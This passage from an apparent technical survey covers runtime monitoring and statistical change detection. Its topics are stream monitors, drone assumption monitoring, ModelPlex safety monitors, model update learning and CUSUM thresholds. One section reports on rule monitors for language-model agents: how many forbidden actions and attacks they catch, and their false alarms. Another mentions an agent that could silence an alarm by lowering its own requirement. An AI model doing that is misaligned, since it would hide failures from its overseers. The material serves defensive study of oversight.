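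Lin and colleagues changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the cart and pole moved very differently than in training, but the robustness stayed high because the controller could handle the changes. A safety margin can therefore miss a regime change. To check the agent's model, the engineer can write a requirement about its prediction errors, such as G (|predicted − observed| < ε), whose robustness is ε minus the largest error. ModelPlex, covered in the next section, derives similar conditions from a model's equations.

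Stream runtime verification computes counts, averages and other values from the trace. The engineer writes equations that define output streams in terms of input streams, and each stream has one value per step. In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues (2022) use the stream language Lola to average a drone's last three altitude readings and check that the average is below 400. In Lola, `altitude[-1|0]` means the previous altitude, or 0 if there is none. An engineer can calculate in advance how much memory a monitor needs, and that amount does not grow with the length of the trace.

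### Four failures in ten calls

For the record service, a simple rule is to raise an alarm when at least 4 of the last 10 calls have failed. In a notation like Lola's, where `toInt` turns true into 1 and false into 0, the rule takes three lines:

```
input  Bool failed
output Int  failures = failures[-1|0] + toInt(failed[now]) - toInt(failed[-10|False])
output Bool alarm    = failures[now] >= 4
```

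After each call, the monitor adds the newest result and drops the one from ten calls earlier. LTL can express the same rule, but it has no counting operator, so a direct translation lists all 210 ways of choosing four calls out of ten. For "at least 40 of the last 100", the list would have more than 10²⁸ entries.

The count is exact, but what it implies about the service is a matter of probability. If calls fail independently with probability q, a given window of ten calls triggers the alarm with probability

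Σ C(10, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 4 to 10.

This probability is about 1.3% before the change, when q = 0.1, and 62% after it, when q = 0.4. Four failures in a window are therefore strong evidence of a change, but a healthy service will sometimes produce them.

The 1.3% also understates the problem, because the monitor checks a new window after every call. A new alarm starts when the latest call fails, the call that drops out of the window had succeeded, and exactly three of the nine calls between them failed. In a healthy service, this happens on about 0.4% of calls, or one new false alarm about every 249 calls. After the change, the alarm comes within 10 calls at least 62% of the time and within 20 calls at least 85% of the time. The average delay is below 17 calls, compared with 24 for the rule that requires three failures in a row. However, that rule raises a false alarm only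 about every 1,110 calls.

A Boolean monitor can't check the underlying expectation, "90% of calls succeed in the long run". However many calls have failed, enough later successes could bring the average back to 90%, so the verdict would always be inconclusive. A rule about rates has to be interpreted statistically, with the engineer stating how often the alarm may be wrong and how quickly it should come. Sequential tests, covered in the section on detecting changes in noisy data, make better use of the evidence than a fixed window.

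### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

A planner can guarantee that a plan will work only if certain assumptions hold. *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* (Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues, 2021) describes monitoring such assumptions for drones. In one mission, a drone searches for a missing person by photographing an area cell by cell.

Explicit assumptions appear in the planner's model. One is that the drone will take a requested photograph before it leaves the cell. Implicit assumptions connect that simplified model to the real world. For example, a photograph covers the whole cell only if the drone is nearly level. If the drone tilts too far, the photograph misses part of the cell, and the searchers may wrongly conclude that the person isn't there. Zudaire and colleagues call this a silent mission failure, because the plan appears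 to have succeeded.

An engineer can find implicit assumptions by comparing the real task with the planner's version of it. The engineer checks whether real conditions guarantee what the planner assumes, and whether achieving the planner's goal also achieves the real one. The second check reveals the tilt problem, because the agent can visit every cell without seeing all the ground.

Suppose an agent's plan needs five customer records. It might explicitly assume that its login remains valid and that its quota covers the calls. It may also implicitly assume that a retry's chance of success doesn't depend on earlier failures, that the records are up to date, and that the record service is the best one available. If the alternative service succeeds 75% of the time, the record service remains the better choice as long as its success rate stays above 75%. A fall from 90% to 80% would make the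 agent's model wrong, but not its choice of tool. An engineer could check the rate against both 90% and 75%, and replace the tool only when the rate falls below 75%.

In real flights with a small drone, the monitor checked that the drone stayed out of no-fly zones and that, during each photograph, it was within 1 metre of its target and tilted by less than about 3 degrees. The monitor found violations when Zudaire and colleagues analysed the flights afterwards, but they do not report how many.

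In simulated patrols by a fixed-wing aircraft, the monitor predicted violations during the flight. The route planner ignored wind, which the researchers gradually increased. The monitor repeatedly simulated the aircraft's path using its own flight model, which included wind. When it predicted that the aircraft would miss a location by more than 100 metres, the system computed new routes until it found one that worked. When the wind later became too strong, the system ordered the aircraft home. In another patrol, the monitor sent its predictions to the mission plan, which skipped one location in a strong headwind and then ended the mission.

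In these flights, a monitor detected that a planner's model no longer fit and triggered a new plan. But they are single demonstrations that give no rate of false or missed alarms. They also depended on engineers who knew that wind mattered and gave the monitor a model of it.

### Rules for language-model agents

Recent runtime verification for language-model agents mostly checks whether they follow rules. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The table shows how often the agent completed permitted tasks and how often it stopped before completing forbidden ones.

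| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Ferrando combined a temporal monitor with one that checked the content and destination of reports. In a scripted test with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and no safe ones.

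General rules can be much less precise. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five such rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o, including one that required approval before any deletion. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so every deletion or payment looked like a violation. A narrower rule that flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data cut the false alarm rate on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70%.

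None of these rules would detect that the record service's success rate had fallen to 60%. ContrAgent comes closest, because each of its contracts separates an assumption about the environment from a guarantee by the agent, and the monitor reports which of the two failed. With a suitable counter, an engineer could write "fewer than 4 of the last 10 lookups failed" as an assumption, and a violation would then indicate a problem with the service instead of the agent. But Xiao and colleagues evaluated ContrAgent on agents' conduct and did not test whether it detects when a tool becomes less reliable during a run.

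Such a test would be difficult to run on existing recordings. Kekatos and colleagues found no timestamps or structured records of the environment's state in any of the three benchmarks they examined. They propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time and the state before and after it. A monitor that compares predicted with actual outcomes would need much the same information.

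### Who writes the specification

Most people who know what a system should do cannot write temporal logic. Specification patterns let them choose a template sentence, such as "if P has occurred, then in response S eventually holds", and fill in the blanks. Software then turns the completed sentence into a formula. Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023) generate both the formula and its automaton this way in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*. Their example is a patient monitor whose thermometer and pulse sensor must each reply in time when the central unit requests data.

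A language model can also draft the specification. In ContrAgent, it turns a written policy into a formula with placeholders, and ordinary software then replaces these with checks from a fixed list. The system translates the result back into English so a person can review it. The reviewer should check the assumptions especially carefully, because a model that drafts both the plan and its specification may leave the same assumption out of both.

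Someone also has to define which events make "approved" or "failed" true, and mistakes in these definitions are easy to miss. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords, and one of them, "ack", was meant to identify approvals but also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and a similar error raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1% without changing the formulas. Ferrando needed 57 lines of code to translate events into the temporal monitor's true-or-false inputs, and no automatic check can confirm that such code preserves the information a rule needs.

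### When the specification is out of date

A specification can become outdated, just as an agent's model can. If requirements change while a monitor is running, restarting it loses what it has already recorded. Carwehl and colleagues instead modify the automaton between events and keep its current state. For example, when they add a glucose sensor to the patient monitor, the automaton keeps its record of which other sensors have replied. This was more than five times faster than installing a new monitor. A person still decides what the new requirement should be.

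Deciding whether to revise a rule is difficult because repeated violations can mean either that the rule is outdated or that the system has become worse. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) has an AI system propose new rules and a separate program, the governor, decide whether to adopt them. The rules have the form "after A, B follows within a given time with at least a given probability". Designers mark the parts that no revision may change and set limits for the rest. The governor tests each proposal on data collected after the AI system chose it, since a rule chosen to fit past data will fit that data well. Events that began under the old rule remain subject to it.

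A good average can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Lanotte simulated a proposal to extend the time allowed for responding to hospital alarms, using 30,000 alarms, about 10% of them critical. Under the new limit, staff responded in time to 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones. The proposal passed a test of the overall rate after 3,321 alarms, but it never passed a test that also required 90% success on critical alarms.

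This protection needs a lot of data. To certify a 90% success rate for critical alarms, the governor needs at least 928 of them, even if every response is on time. If only 1% of alarms are critical, it must wait for about 92,800 alarms. The certificate covers only the period in which the governor collected the data, and another regime change could outdate the new rule as soon as it takes effect.

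For the record service, the agent's estimate of the success rate should fall to 60% after the change, but the plan's requirement of at least 75% should stay, because a better service is available. A designer can enforce this by not letting the agent revise the requirement below 75%. The agent then can't silence the alarm by lowering the requirement and has to change the plan.

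## Checking observed behaviour against a formal model

In the drone flights, engineers chose by hand which assumptions to monitor, so they could have left one out. ModelPlex, part of the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the checks from a safety proof. An engineer first proves that a controller is safe in a model of the physical world. ModelPlex then turns that model into a formula about sensor readings. As long as the readings satisfy the formula, the proof also applies to the real machine.

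### From a safety proof to a monitor

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains the method, which has four steps.

1. The engineer writes a hybrid program, which combines control decisions with differential equations for physical motion. It usually has the form (ctrl; plant)\*: the controller chooses an action, the physical world (the "plant") responds, and the two repeat any number of times. The program can leave choices open, such as "brake or accelerate".
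2. The engineer proves A → [(ctrl; plant)\*] S, which means that every run starting in a state that satisfies A ends in a state that satisfies S, the safety condition. The proof needs an invariant J, a statement that is true at the start, stays true through each round and implies S.
3. ModelPlex writes down the condition that some run of one round leads from the old values x to the new values x⁺.
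4. Further proof steps remove the program from this condition and leave only arithmetic, which a computer can evaluate quickly while the machine is running.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, illustrate the last step with a program that either adds 1 to a or sets b to any value up to 3. The resulting formula is

(a⁺ = a + 1 ∧ b⁺ = b) ∨ (a⁺ = a ∧ b⁺ ≤ 3).

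Starting from a = 2 and b = 3, a change to a = 3 and b = 3 satisfies the formula, but a change to a = 2 and b = 4 violates it because no run of the program produces that result.

Every run of the model preserves the invariant J, so an observed step that satisfies the formula also preserves J, and the machine is still safe. If a step violates the formula, it doesn't fit the model. The safety proof then no longer applies, and the machine may or may not be in danger.

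The formula from the proof takes speed and stopping distance into account, so it can fail while there is still time to act. If the monitor instead checked the safety condition itself, for example that a car stays at least a foot from other cars, a collision might already be inevitable by the time the condition failed. Ordinary software can often stop and handle an error after it occurs, but a car can't go back and brake earlier.

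ModelPlex produces two kinds of monitor. A controller monitor uses only the control part of the program to check whether the model permits an action. It runs before the action takes effect, so the system can substitute a safe fallback. A model monitor uses the whole round to check whether the world responded as modelled, so it has to wait for the outcome.

Only the model monitor can detect a regime change in the environment. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that a proof can't show whether its model is realistic. Platzer's example is a model of a bouncing ball that loses no energy when it hits the ground. The safety proof is correct, but a real ball violates the monitors because it bounces a little lower each time.

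### A car on a slippery road

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of a train that must stop before a certain point. The same model suits a car approaching a stop line, where d is the distance to the line in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. Suppose the car can accelerate at A = 2 m/s², brake at B = 8 m/s², and choose a new action at least every T = 0.5 seconds.

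The invariant is v²/2B ≤ d, which means that the car can still stop in time. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ d.

The first two terms are the distance the car covers while accelerating, and the third is its stopping distance from the higher speed. This condition is the core of the controller monitor. If the controller commands an acceleration a (negative for braking) and the next reading comes t seconds later, the model monitor checks that

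v⁺ = v + at and d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2.

Now suppose the road has become slippery, so that the brakes achieve only 4 m/s².

| | First half-second | Second half-second |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed at the start | 40 m, 20 m/s | 29.75 m, 21 m/s |
| Command | accelerate | brake |
| Controller monitor | permitted, since 37.8 ≤ 40 | permitted |
| Model's prediction | 29.75 m, 21 m/s | 20.25 m, 17 m/s |
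| Observation | 29.75 m, 21 m/s | 19.75 m, 19 m/s |
| Model monitor | satisfied | violated |

The controller monitor is satisfied throughout, because the controller chooses only actions that the model permits. The model monitor detects the change at the first reading after the car brakes. It couldn't have done so earlier, because the car accelerates as predicted and the slippery road doesn't affect the data until the car brakes.

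The alarm still comes too late. At 19 m/s the car now needs 45 metres to stop but has less than 20, so it crosses the line at about 14 m/s. Even braking at the start would have failed, because the car would have needed 50 metres and had only 40.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can keep the system safe after a violation, but the proof relies on assumptions that fail on the slippery road. After a controller violation, the fallback replaces the bad action before it takes effect, and the physical world must then behave as modelled. After a model violation, the fallback would have to act at the start of the step that went wrong, and the world would have to follow the model again. On the slippery road, the monitor detects the problem only at the end of the step, and the brakes remain weak.

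An exact model monitor is also too strict for practical use, since wheels always slip a little. Mitsch and Platzer therefore let the actual effect differ from the command by up to Δ, and the monitor checks whether any value in that range explains the observation. With Δ = 1 m/s², it would accept any speed from 16.5 to 17.5 m/s after the second half-second. But the proof can then assume only 7 m/s² of braking, so the car must allow 28.6 metres instead of 25 to stop from 20 m/s. A wider range would reduce alarms further, but the car would have to allow even more stopping distance, and the monitor would miss larger changes.

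A formal model can differ even from a simulator. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved collision avoidance for a car on a highway and derived conditions for checking two neural-network controllers. Such conditions can be used to override a network's forbidden actions, to pick its most probable permitted action, or to check a network in advance for every state the invariant allows. The simulator used to train these networks differed significantly from the case study's specification, and Prebet and colleagues found many states in which the networks acted unsafely.

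### Learning with several candidate models

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) recommends that when a system's predictions fail, it should work out why, build a corrected model and derive new control logic with a proof. A moving car has little time to do this. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) instead prepare several models in advance and let the agent eliminate the wrong ones as it acts.

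Fulton and Platzer produce the candidate models with verification-preserving model updates. Each update takes a model and its safety proof and returns a changed model with a new proof. One update replaces an unknown parameter, such as braking force, with a measured value. Another adds a disturbance term and adjusts the controller to allow for it. A third replaces worst-case bounds with closer approximations, and a fourth turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. A fifth learns linear differential equations from recorded data and builds a controller and a proof for them. These computations are slow, so Fulton and Platzer consider them easiest to do before deployment.

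At run time, model update learning repeats four steps:

1. Delete every model whose model monitor rejects the last observed transition.
2. List the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models permit.
3. Let the reinforcement learner choose one of these actions.
4. Carry it out, observe the new state and reward, and update the learner.

Suppose the car has two candidate models, a dry road with 8 m/s² of braking and a wet road with 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the dry-road model permits acceleration with at least 37.8 metres left, and the wet-road model with at least 65.4 metres. The car has to obey the stricter limit until it can rule out the wet road. Accelerating can't show which model is right, because both predict the same speed. If the car instead brakes for half a second while it is still 100 metres away, the dry-road model predicts 16 m/s and the wet-road model 18 m/s, so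 a single observation of its speed eliminates one of them.

At a rate set by the designer, Fulton and Platzer's active version chooses a safe action that will eliminate a model, if such an action exists. This is a form of probing, but the agent has a list of possible changes and a description of how each would appear.

The safety theorem states that the system never enters an unsafe state if the following conditions hold:

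- The initial set contains an accurate model, with a valid safety proof, and the real environment always behaves as that model allows.
- The system starts in a state that meets the accurate model's initial conditions.
- In every state, at least one action is safe under all the remaining models.

The algorithm never deletes the accurate model, because that model fits every transition. Every action therefore has to satisfy the accurate model's controller monitor, so that model's safety proof covers every step.

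A second theorem concerns the active version. If, in every state, each false model has an action that is safe under all models and would show that it is false, then the probability that any false model remains tends to zero. This condition is demanding. For instance, on a long descent where the car has to brake continuously, two models that differ only in engine power would both remain.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car in front. An unknown factor multiplied the effect of each acceleration command. Over 1,000 simulated training episodes of up to 100 steps, model update learning had no safety violations. It had 204 fewer crashes than Justified Speculative Control, an earlier method that uses a single model, and earned substantially more reward. In a second study, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a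 pedestrian. The method restored the full set of candidate models when the car switched tasks.

These results support the theorem, but they don't test the method against a regime change. The unknown factor could change between episodes but was constant within each. In the second study, the system did not have to detect when one task ended and the next began. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors into Python by hand and ran them on simplified models, so the proofs did not cover the code that ran.

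### When the candidates fail

The safety theorem holds only if at least one candidate is accurate. Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s². The wet-road model allows the car to be 50 metres from the line at 20 m/s, but on ice it needs 100 metres to stop. The first braking step contradicts both candidates, but by then the car cannot stop before the line.

A true value between the candidates is less dangerous, but it also leads the algorithm to delete every model. With braking of 5 m/s², the wet-road model's limits would have kept the car safe, but the algorithm deletes that model because its exact prediction is wrong. An engineer can avoid this by using models that cover ranges of values, though this brings the extra caution described above.

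An empty set of remaining models is strong evidence that no candidate was accurate for the whole run, and it is proof if the measurements are exact. Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm allows an action if all the remaining models permit it, so when no models remain, it allows every action. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that one of the candidates is accurate, but a real system has to check for it, raise an alarm and switch to a fallback.

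Deletion also causes a problem when regimes recur. Suppose the car has ruled out the wet road and deleted that model, which makes it more efficient, and then it starts to rain. The car still follows the dry-road limits, so it accelerates with 40 metres left and runs over the line, as in the table.

Restoring the full set after an alarm doesn't fully solve this. In Fulton and Platzer's second study, this is safe because every state in which one task ends is also a safe starting state for the next. That isn't guaranteed when a change is unannounced. A car 40 metres from the line at 20 m/s is safe under the dry-road model, but no action makes it safe under the wet-road model. To be ready for unannounced rain, the car would always have to keep to the wet-road limits, so deleting the wet-road model would have no benefit. A designer therefore has to decide which changes the agent must survive without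 warning and keep the models for those changes permanently. Deletion is suitable for facts that stay fixed during a run, such as the weight of a load.

Sensor noise can also cause a monitor to discard a correct model. If the dry-road model predicts 17 m/s and the speedometer reads 17.1 m/s, a monitor that requires an exact match treats the difference as a contradiction.

### Allowing for measurement error

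Mitsch and Platzer deal with noise by assuming that each reading differs from the true value by at most a known amount Δ. Their monitor checks whether some value within Δ of the first reading could lead, under the model, to some value within Δ of the second. The controller must meet a stricter condition, because its actions have to be safe for every value within Δ of the reading. If both conditions hold, the invariant does too.

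A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss gradual drift, because it doesn't take earlier comparisons into account and small deviations in the same direction can add up. Over n steps, the true value can drift from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) without triggering an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer fix this with a rolling estimate, which keeps only the possible true values consistent with all the readings so far.

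Suppose the model assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed, and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 units.

| Reading | True speeds consistent with this reading | True speeds consistent with all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | none |

Neighbouring readings never differ by more than 0.2, so the simpler monitor accepts them all. The rolling monitor raises an alarm at the fourth reading because no constant speed fits all four. It needs to store only the two ends of the current range.

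Mitsch and Platzer tested monitors on simulated aircraft, a water tank and a train, with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, the train monitor still missed no deviations and raised false alarms in 2% of the steps that needed no alarm. The aircraft monitor also missed none, but its false alarm rate was 19%, based on only five short runs. For the water tank, 6% of the steps without an alarm should have had one. A missed deviation is not necessarily dangerous, because the controller keeps a safety margin.

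Deriving a monitor for a ground robot with imperfect sensors took about half an hour and produced a formula with 10,980 operators. The derivation happens before deployment, so at run time the computer only has to evaluate the formula.

The approach assumes that sensor error never exceeds a fixed limit, Δ, but many sensors have no such limit. If errors follow a normal distribution and the engineer sets Δ at three standard deviations, the error will exceed Δ in about one reading in 370. At two readings a second, this happens about once every three minutes, and each time it could trigger a false alarm or cause a true model to be deleted.

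Feng and colleagues replace the firm limit with a probability. Their system estimates unknown quantities, such as how strongly a train responds to its brakes, from noisy measurements. Its bounds on these quantities start cautious and tighten as data arrive. Each update has a small probability of producing a wrong bound. The system subtracts that probability from a fixed safety budget ε, so the train stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε over the whole run.

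If a constant quantity is measured n times with standard deviation σ, the bound must lie σz/√n beyond the average, where z depends on the permitted probability of error. For a probability of one in a million, z is about 4.75. If σ is 0.5 m/s², a single measurement then needs a margin of 2.4 m/s², but the average of 25 needs only 0.48 m/s². The component that decides how to weight the measurements has no access to their values, because it could otherwise select the most favourable ones and make the bound unsound.

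This solves the noise problem but not regime changes. The guarantee assumes that the unknown quantities stay fixed, and the system only tightens its bounds, so if the brakes wear down, it keeps the old, optimistic bound. One version handles a track whose slope varies, by loosening its bound on the slope as the train moves, but the engineer must supply a limit on how quickly the slope changes. A similar limit might cover slow brake wear, but an abrupt change has no such limit.

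### When the model is a set of probabilities

Like the Boolean monitors described earlier, a formal model monitor can't check the record service's success rate. Every sequence of successes and failures is possible under the model "always 0.9", so no observation contradicts that model, and model update learning could never delete it.

A formal monitor can show that an observation is impossible under a model, but not that it is too improbable to accept. For the record service, the formal monitor can still check fixed limits, such as a guarantee that every reply arrives within ten seconds, while a statistical detector tracks the success rate.

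*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) combines formal reasoning with learned probabilities. It uses hidden Markov models, in which a system moves between states with certain probabilities and the monitor receives only noisy observations of the current state. For example, a landing aircraft's camera gives uncertain positions for vehicles near the runway. The method estimates the probabilities from simulated runs, which provide little data on rare situations. It therefore gives each probability a range instead of a single value, with wider ranges where data are scarce.

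The monitor uses the observations so far to calculate the risk of a safety violation within a set number of steps, assuming the most dangerous combination of probabilities that the ranges allow. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, its estimate is never lower than that of a monitor that has the exact values. The calculation takes polynomial time, so it remains manageable as the record of observations grows.

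In one test with two robots, a monitor that used single-value probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, usually slightly. A monitor that used probability ranges almost always overestimated it. In a test designed to include very rare situations, the single-value monitor sometimes rated a high risk as low. In most tests, the monitor with ranges missed fewer dangerous runs than the ideal monitor and raised only modestly more false alarms. Two methods that learned directly from observations, without a model of the system's states, were less accurate.

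The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the researchers withheld some state variables. There the monitor with ranges sometimes underestimated the risk, because the mathematical guarantees require the model to have the right states. Model size was another limit. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and on one with 21,520 states, learning did not finish in 12 hours. In one of the smaller tests, the monitor with ranges took 20 milliseconds to estimate the risk, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the single-value monitor.

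The ranges protect against having too little data, but not against data from an old regime. Suppose the learned range for the record service's success rate is 85% to 95%, and the learning method gives this range the weight of at least 100 earlier calls. The rate then falls, and only 60 of the next 100 calls succeed. Because this result is outside the range, the method gives the old data the smallest permitted weight, which is 100 calls. The lower end becomes (100 × 0.85 + 60)/200 = 72.5%, and the upper end becomes (100 × 0.95 + 60)/200 = 77.5%. The new range contains neither the old rate nor the new one. If another service succeeds 75% of the time, the agent can't tell from this range which service is better.

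## Detecting a change in noisy data and setting the threshold

Any sequence of successes and failures is possible at a success rate of 90%, so a monitor for the record service must add up evidence over many calls. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, does this with a single running number.

### A sum that never falls below zero

CUSUM needs the probability of each outcome in the old regime, f₀, and in the new one, f₁. The log-likelihood ratio of an outcome x is

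ℓ(x) = ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)],

which is positive if the outcome is more likely in the new regime. For the record service, the values are those of the slow Bayesian learner described earlier, with the signs reversed: −0.405 for a success and +1.386 for a failure. The monitor starts at W₀ = 0 and after each call computes

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)).

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. In the run below, b is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, S is a success, and F is a failure. The success rate falls after call 6.

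| Calls | Outcomes | Sum after each call |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | S F S S S S | 0, 1.39, 0.98, 0.58, 0.17, 0 |
| 7–12 | F S F F S S | 1.39, 0.98, 2.37, 3.75, 3.35, 2.94 |
| 13–19 | F S F S F S F | 4.33, 3.92, 5.31, 4.90, 6.29, 5.88, 7.27 |

The alarm comes at call 19, although the service never failed three times in a row. The most likely time of the change is the last call at which the sum was zero, here call 6. The agent can use this estimate to choose which outcomes to include when it re-estimates the success rate.

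Before the change, the sum tends to fall by 0.226 per call, so it stays close to zero. After the change, it rises by 0.311 per call on average and takes about 6.9/0.311 ≈ 22 calls to reach the threshold. (This run was quicker because 7 of the 13 calls after the change failed.) The estimate is the same after 100 good calls as after 100,000, because the sum can't be below zero when the change happens.

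### The average run length

The average run length to false alarm, or ARL, is the average number of steps before the alarm if the regime never changes. With a threshold of ln 1000, the ARL is at least 1,000. The proof uses a related detector, the Shiryaev-Roberts test, which computes

Tₙ = (1 + Tₙ₋₁) · exp(ℓ(xₙ)), starting from T₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when T reaches 1,000.

T is like the capital of a gambler who adds one coin before every call and bets everything on the new regime. A failure multiplies the capital by 4 and a success multiplies it by 2/3. In the old regime this is a fair game, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the gambler's expected capital equals the expected number of coins added. If the gambler stops when the capital reaches 1,000, the average number of coins added must be at least 1,000, and so must the average number of calls. CUSUM's sum is the logarithm of the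 largest product of these multipliers over all possible starting calls, while T adds all the products together, so CUSUM can't raise its alarm any earlier than T.

The guarantee is conservative. For the record service, CUSUM's actual ARL at this threshold is about 8,900 calls, and the average delay is 21 calls. Lowering the threshold to 4.75 still gives an ARL of about 1,100 calls and shortens the average delay to about 15. The rule of three failures in a row has almost the same ARL as the lower threshold, but its average delay is 24 calls.

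The time to a false alarm also varies widely around its average. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) simulated a Shiryaev-Roberts detector 100,000 times on data with no change, with a target ARL of one million steps. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million steps, but a quarter of the alarms came within 320,000. An engineer may therefore also want to limit the probability of an early false alarm. By the gambling argument, a threshold of 1,000 keeps the probability of a false alarm within the first m calls to at most m/1,000.

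### Lorden's bound

No detector is best for every possible time of change. For example, one that always raises an alarm at call 500, whatever the data, would be unbeatable if the change came at call 499. In 1971 Gary Lorden therefore proposed judging a detector by its worst-case average delay over all possible times of change and all possible data before the change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains how this led to the first proof that CUSUM is close to optimal.

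For any detector with an ARL of at least γ, the worst-case average delay is at least about

ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, 0.311 in the example. As γ grows, the ratio of CUSUM's delay to this bound approaches 1. At γ = 1,000 the formula gives 22 calls, more than the 15 that CUSUM needs with its threshold of 4.75, because the formula ignores constants that matter at short run lengths. A later result has no such gap. As *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains, Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. The Shiryaev-Roberts test is optimal by a different measure, the average delay for a change in the distant future.

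These results assume that the observations are independent and that the engineer knows both regimes. They also show a limit on what better statistics can achieve. If a delay of 15 calls is too long for the record service, the engineer has to accept more false alarms or find more informative data, such as response times.

### Choosing the threshold

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10/0.311 ≈ 7.4 calls to CUSUM's delay, but it doubles or triples the delay of the rule that counts consecutive failures.

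The threshold can be set by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from late detection. For example, suppose a needless round of re-planning is as bad as 20 failed calls, and the success rate falls once in 10,000 calls. After a fall, the agent keeps using a service that succeeds 60% of the time until the alarm, although another succeeds 75% of the time. This leads to an expected 0.15 additional failures per call.

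| Threshold | Average calls until a false alarm | Average delay in calls | Cost of false alarms per 10,000 calls | Cost of delay per 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 1,100 | 15 | 182 | 2 |
| 6.9 | 8,900 | 21 | 22 | 3 |
| 9.2 | 90,000 | 29 | 2 | 4 |
| 11.5 | 900,000 | 36 | 0.2 | 5 |

The best threshold in this example is about 10.7, much higher than the two discussed so far. A low threshold makes sense if changes are frequent, if the agent can check an alarm with little effort before it re-plans, or if each call on the wrong model can do serious harm.

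An engineer who can simulate the old regime can set a tighter threshold than the proof gives. Vovk and colleagues wanted at most a 1% chance that their conformal version of CUSUM, described below, would raise a false alarm in a million steps. They used 100,000 simulated runs to choose a threshold of 400,000 on the non-logarithmic scale. The threshold will be wrong, however, if the simulation doesn't match the actual old regime.

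### When nobody knows the new success rate

The CUSUM above uses 60% as the new success rate, but an engineer rarely knows the size of a change in advance. If the rate falls only to 80%, the sum changes on average by 0.2 × 1.386 − 0.8 × 0.405 ≈ −0.047 per call. It still drifts downwards, so any alarm would come from a chance run of failures.

The generalized likelihood ratio test estimates the new rate from the data. For every earlier call k, it finds the rate q that best explains all the outcomes since k, and it then takes the largest result:

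Gₙ = max over k and q of Σ ln [f_q(xᵢ) / f₀(xᵢ)], summed over i = k to n.

If 14 of the last 40 calls failed, the best-fitting failure rate is 35%, and these calls contribute 40 × [0.35 ln(0.35/0.1) + 0.65 ln(0.65/0.9)] ≈ 9.1.

Choosing the best rate after seeing the data makes the game unfair, so a threshold of ln 1000 no longer guarantees an ARL of 1,000. If the normal failure rate is 10%, three failures in a row reach that threshold, because the best-fitting rate is 100% and 3 × ln(1/0.1) = ln 1000. The test also has to keep its history, and its memory and computing time grow at least in proportion to the number of observations (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022, *E-detectors*). Engineers often limit it to a window of recent data, but the best window size depends on the unknown size of the change.

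Averaging several tests avoids both problems. The engineer runs one Shiryaev-Roberts test for each of several possible new rates, such as 80%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and raises an alarm when the average T reaches 1,000. An average of fair games is still fair, so the ARL is still at least 1,000. If the true rate is one of the five, the alarm is raised by the time that rate's own T reaches 5,000. After a fall to 60%, this adds at most about ln 5/0.311 ≈ 5 calls to the delay.

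### A probability for every possible time of change

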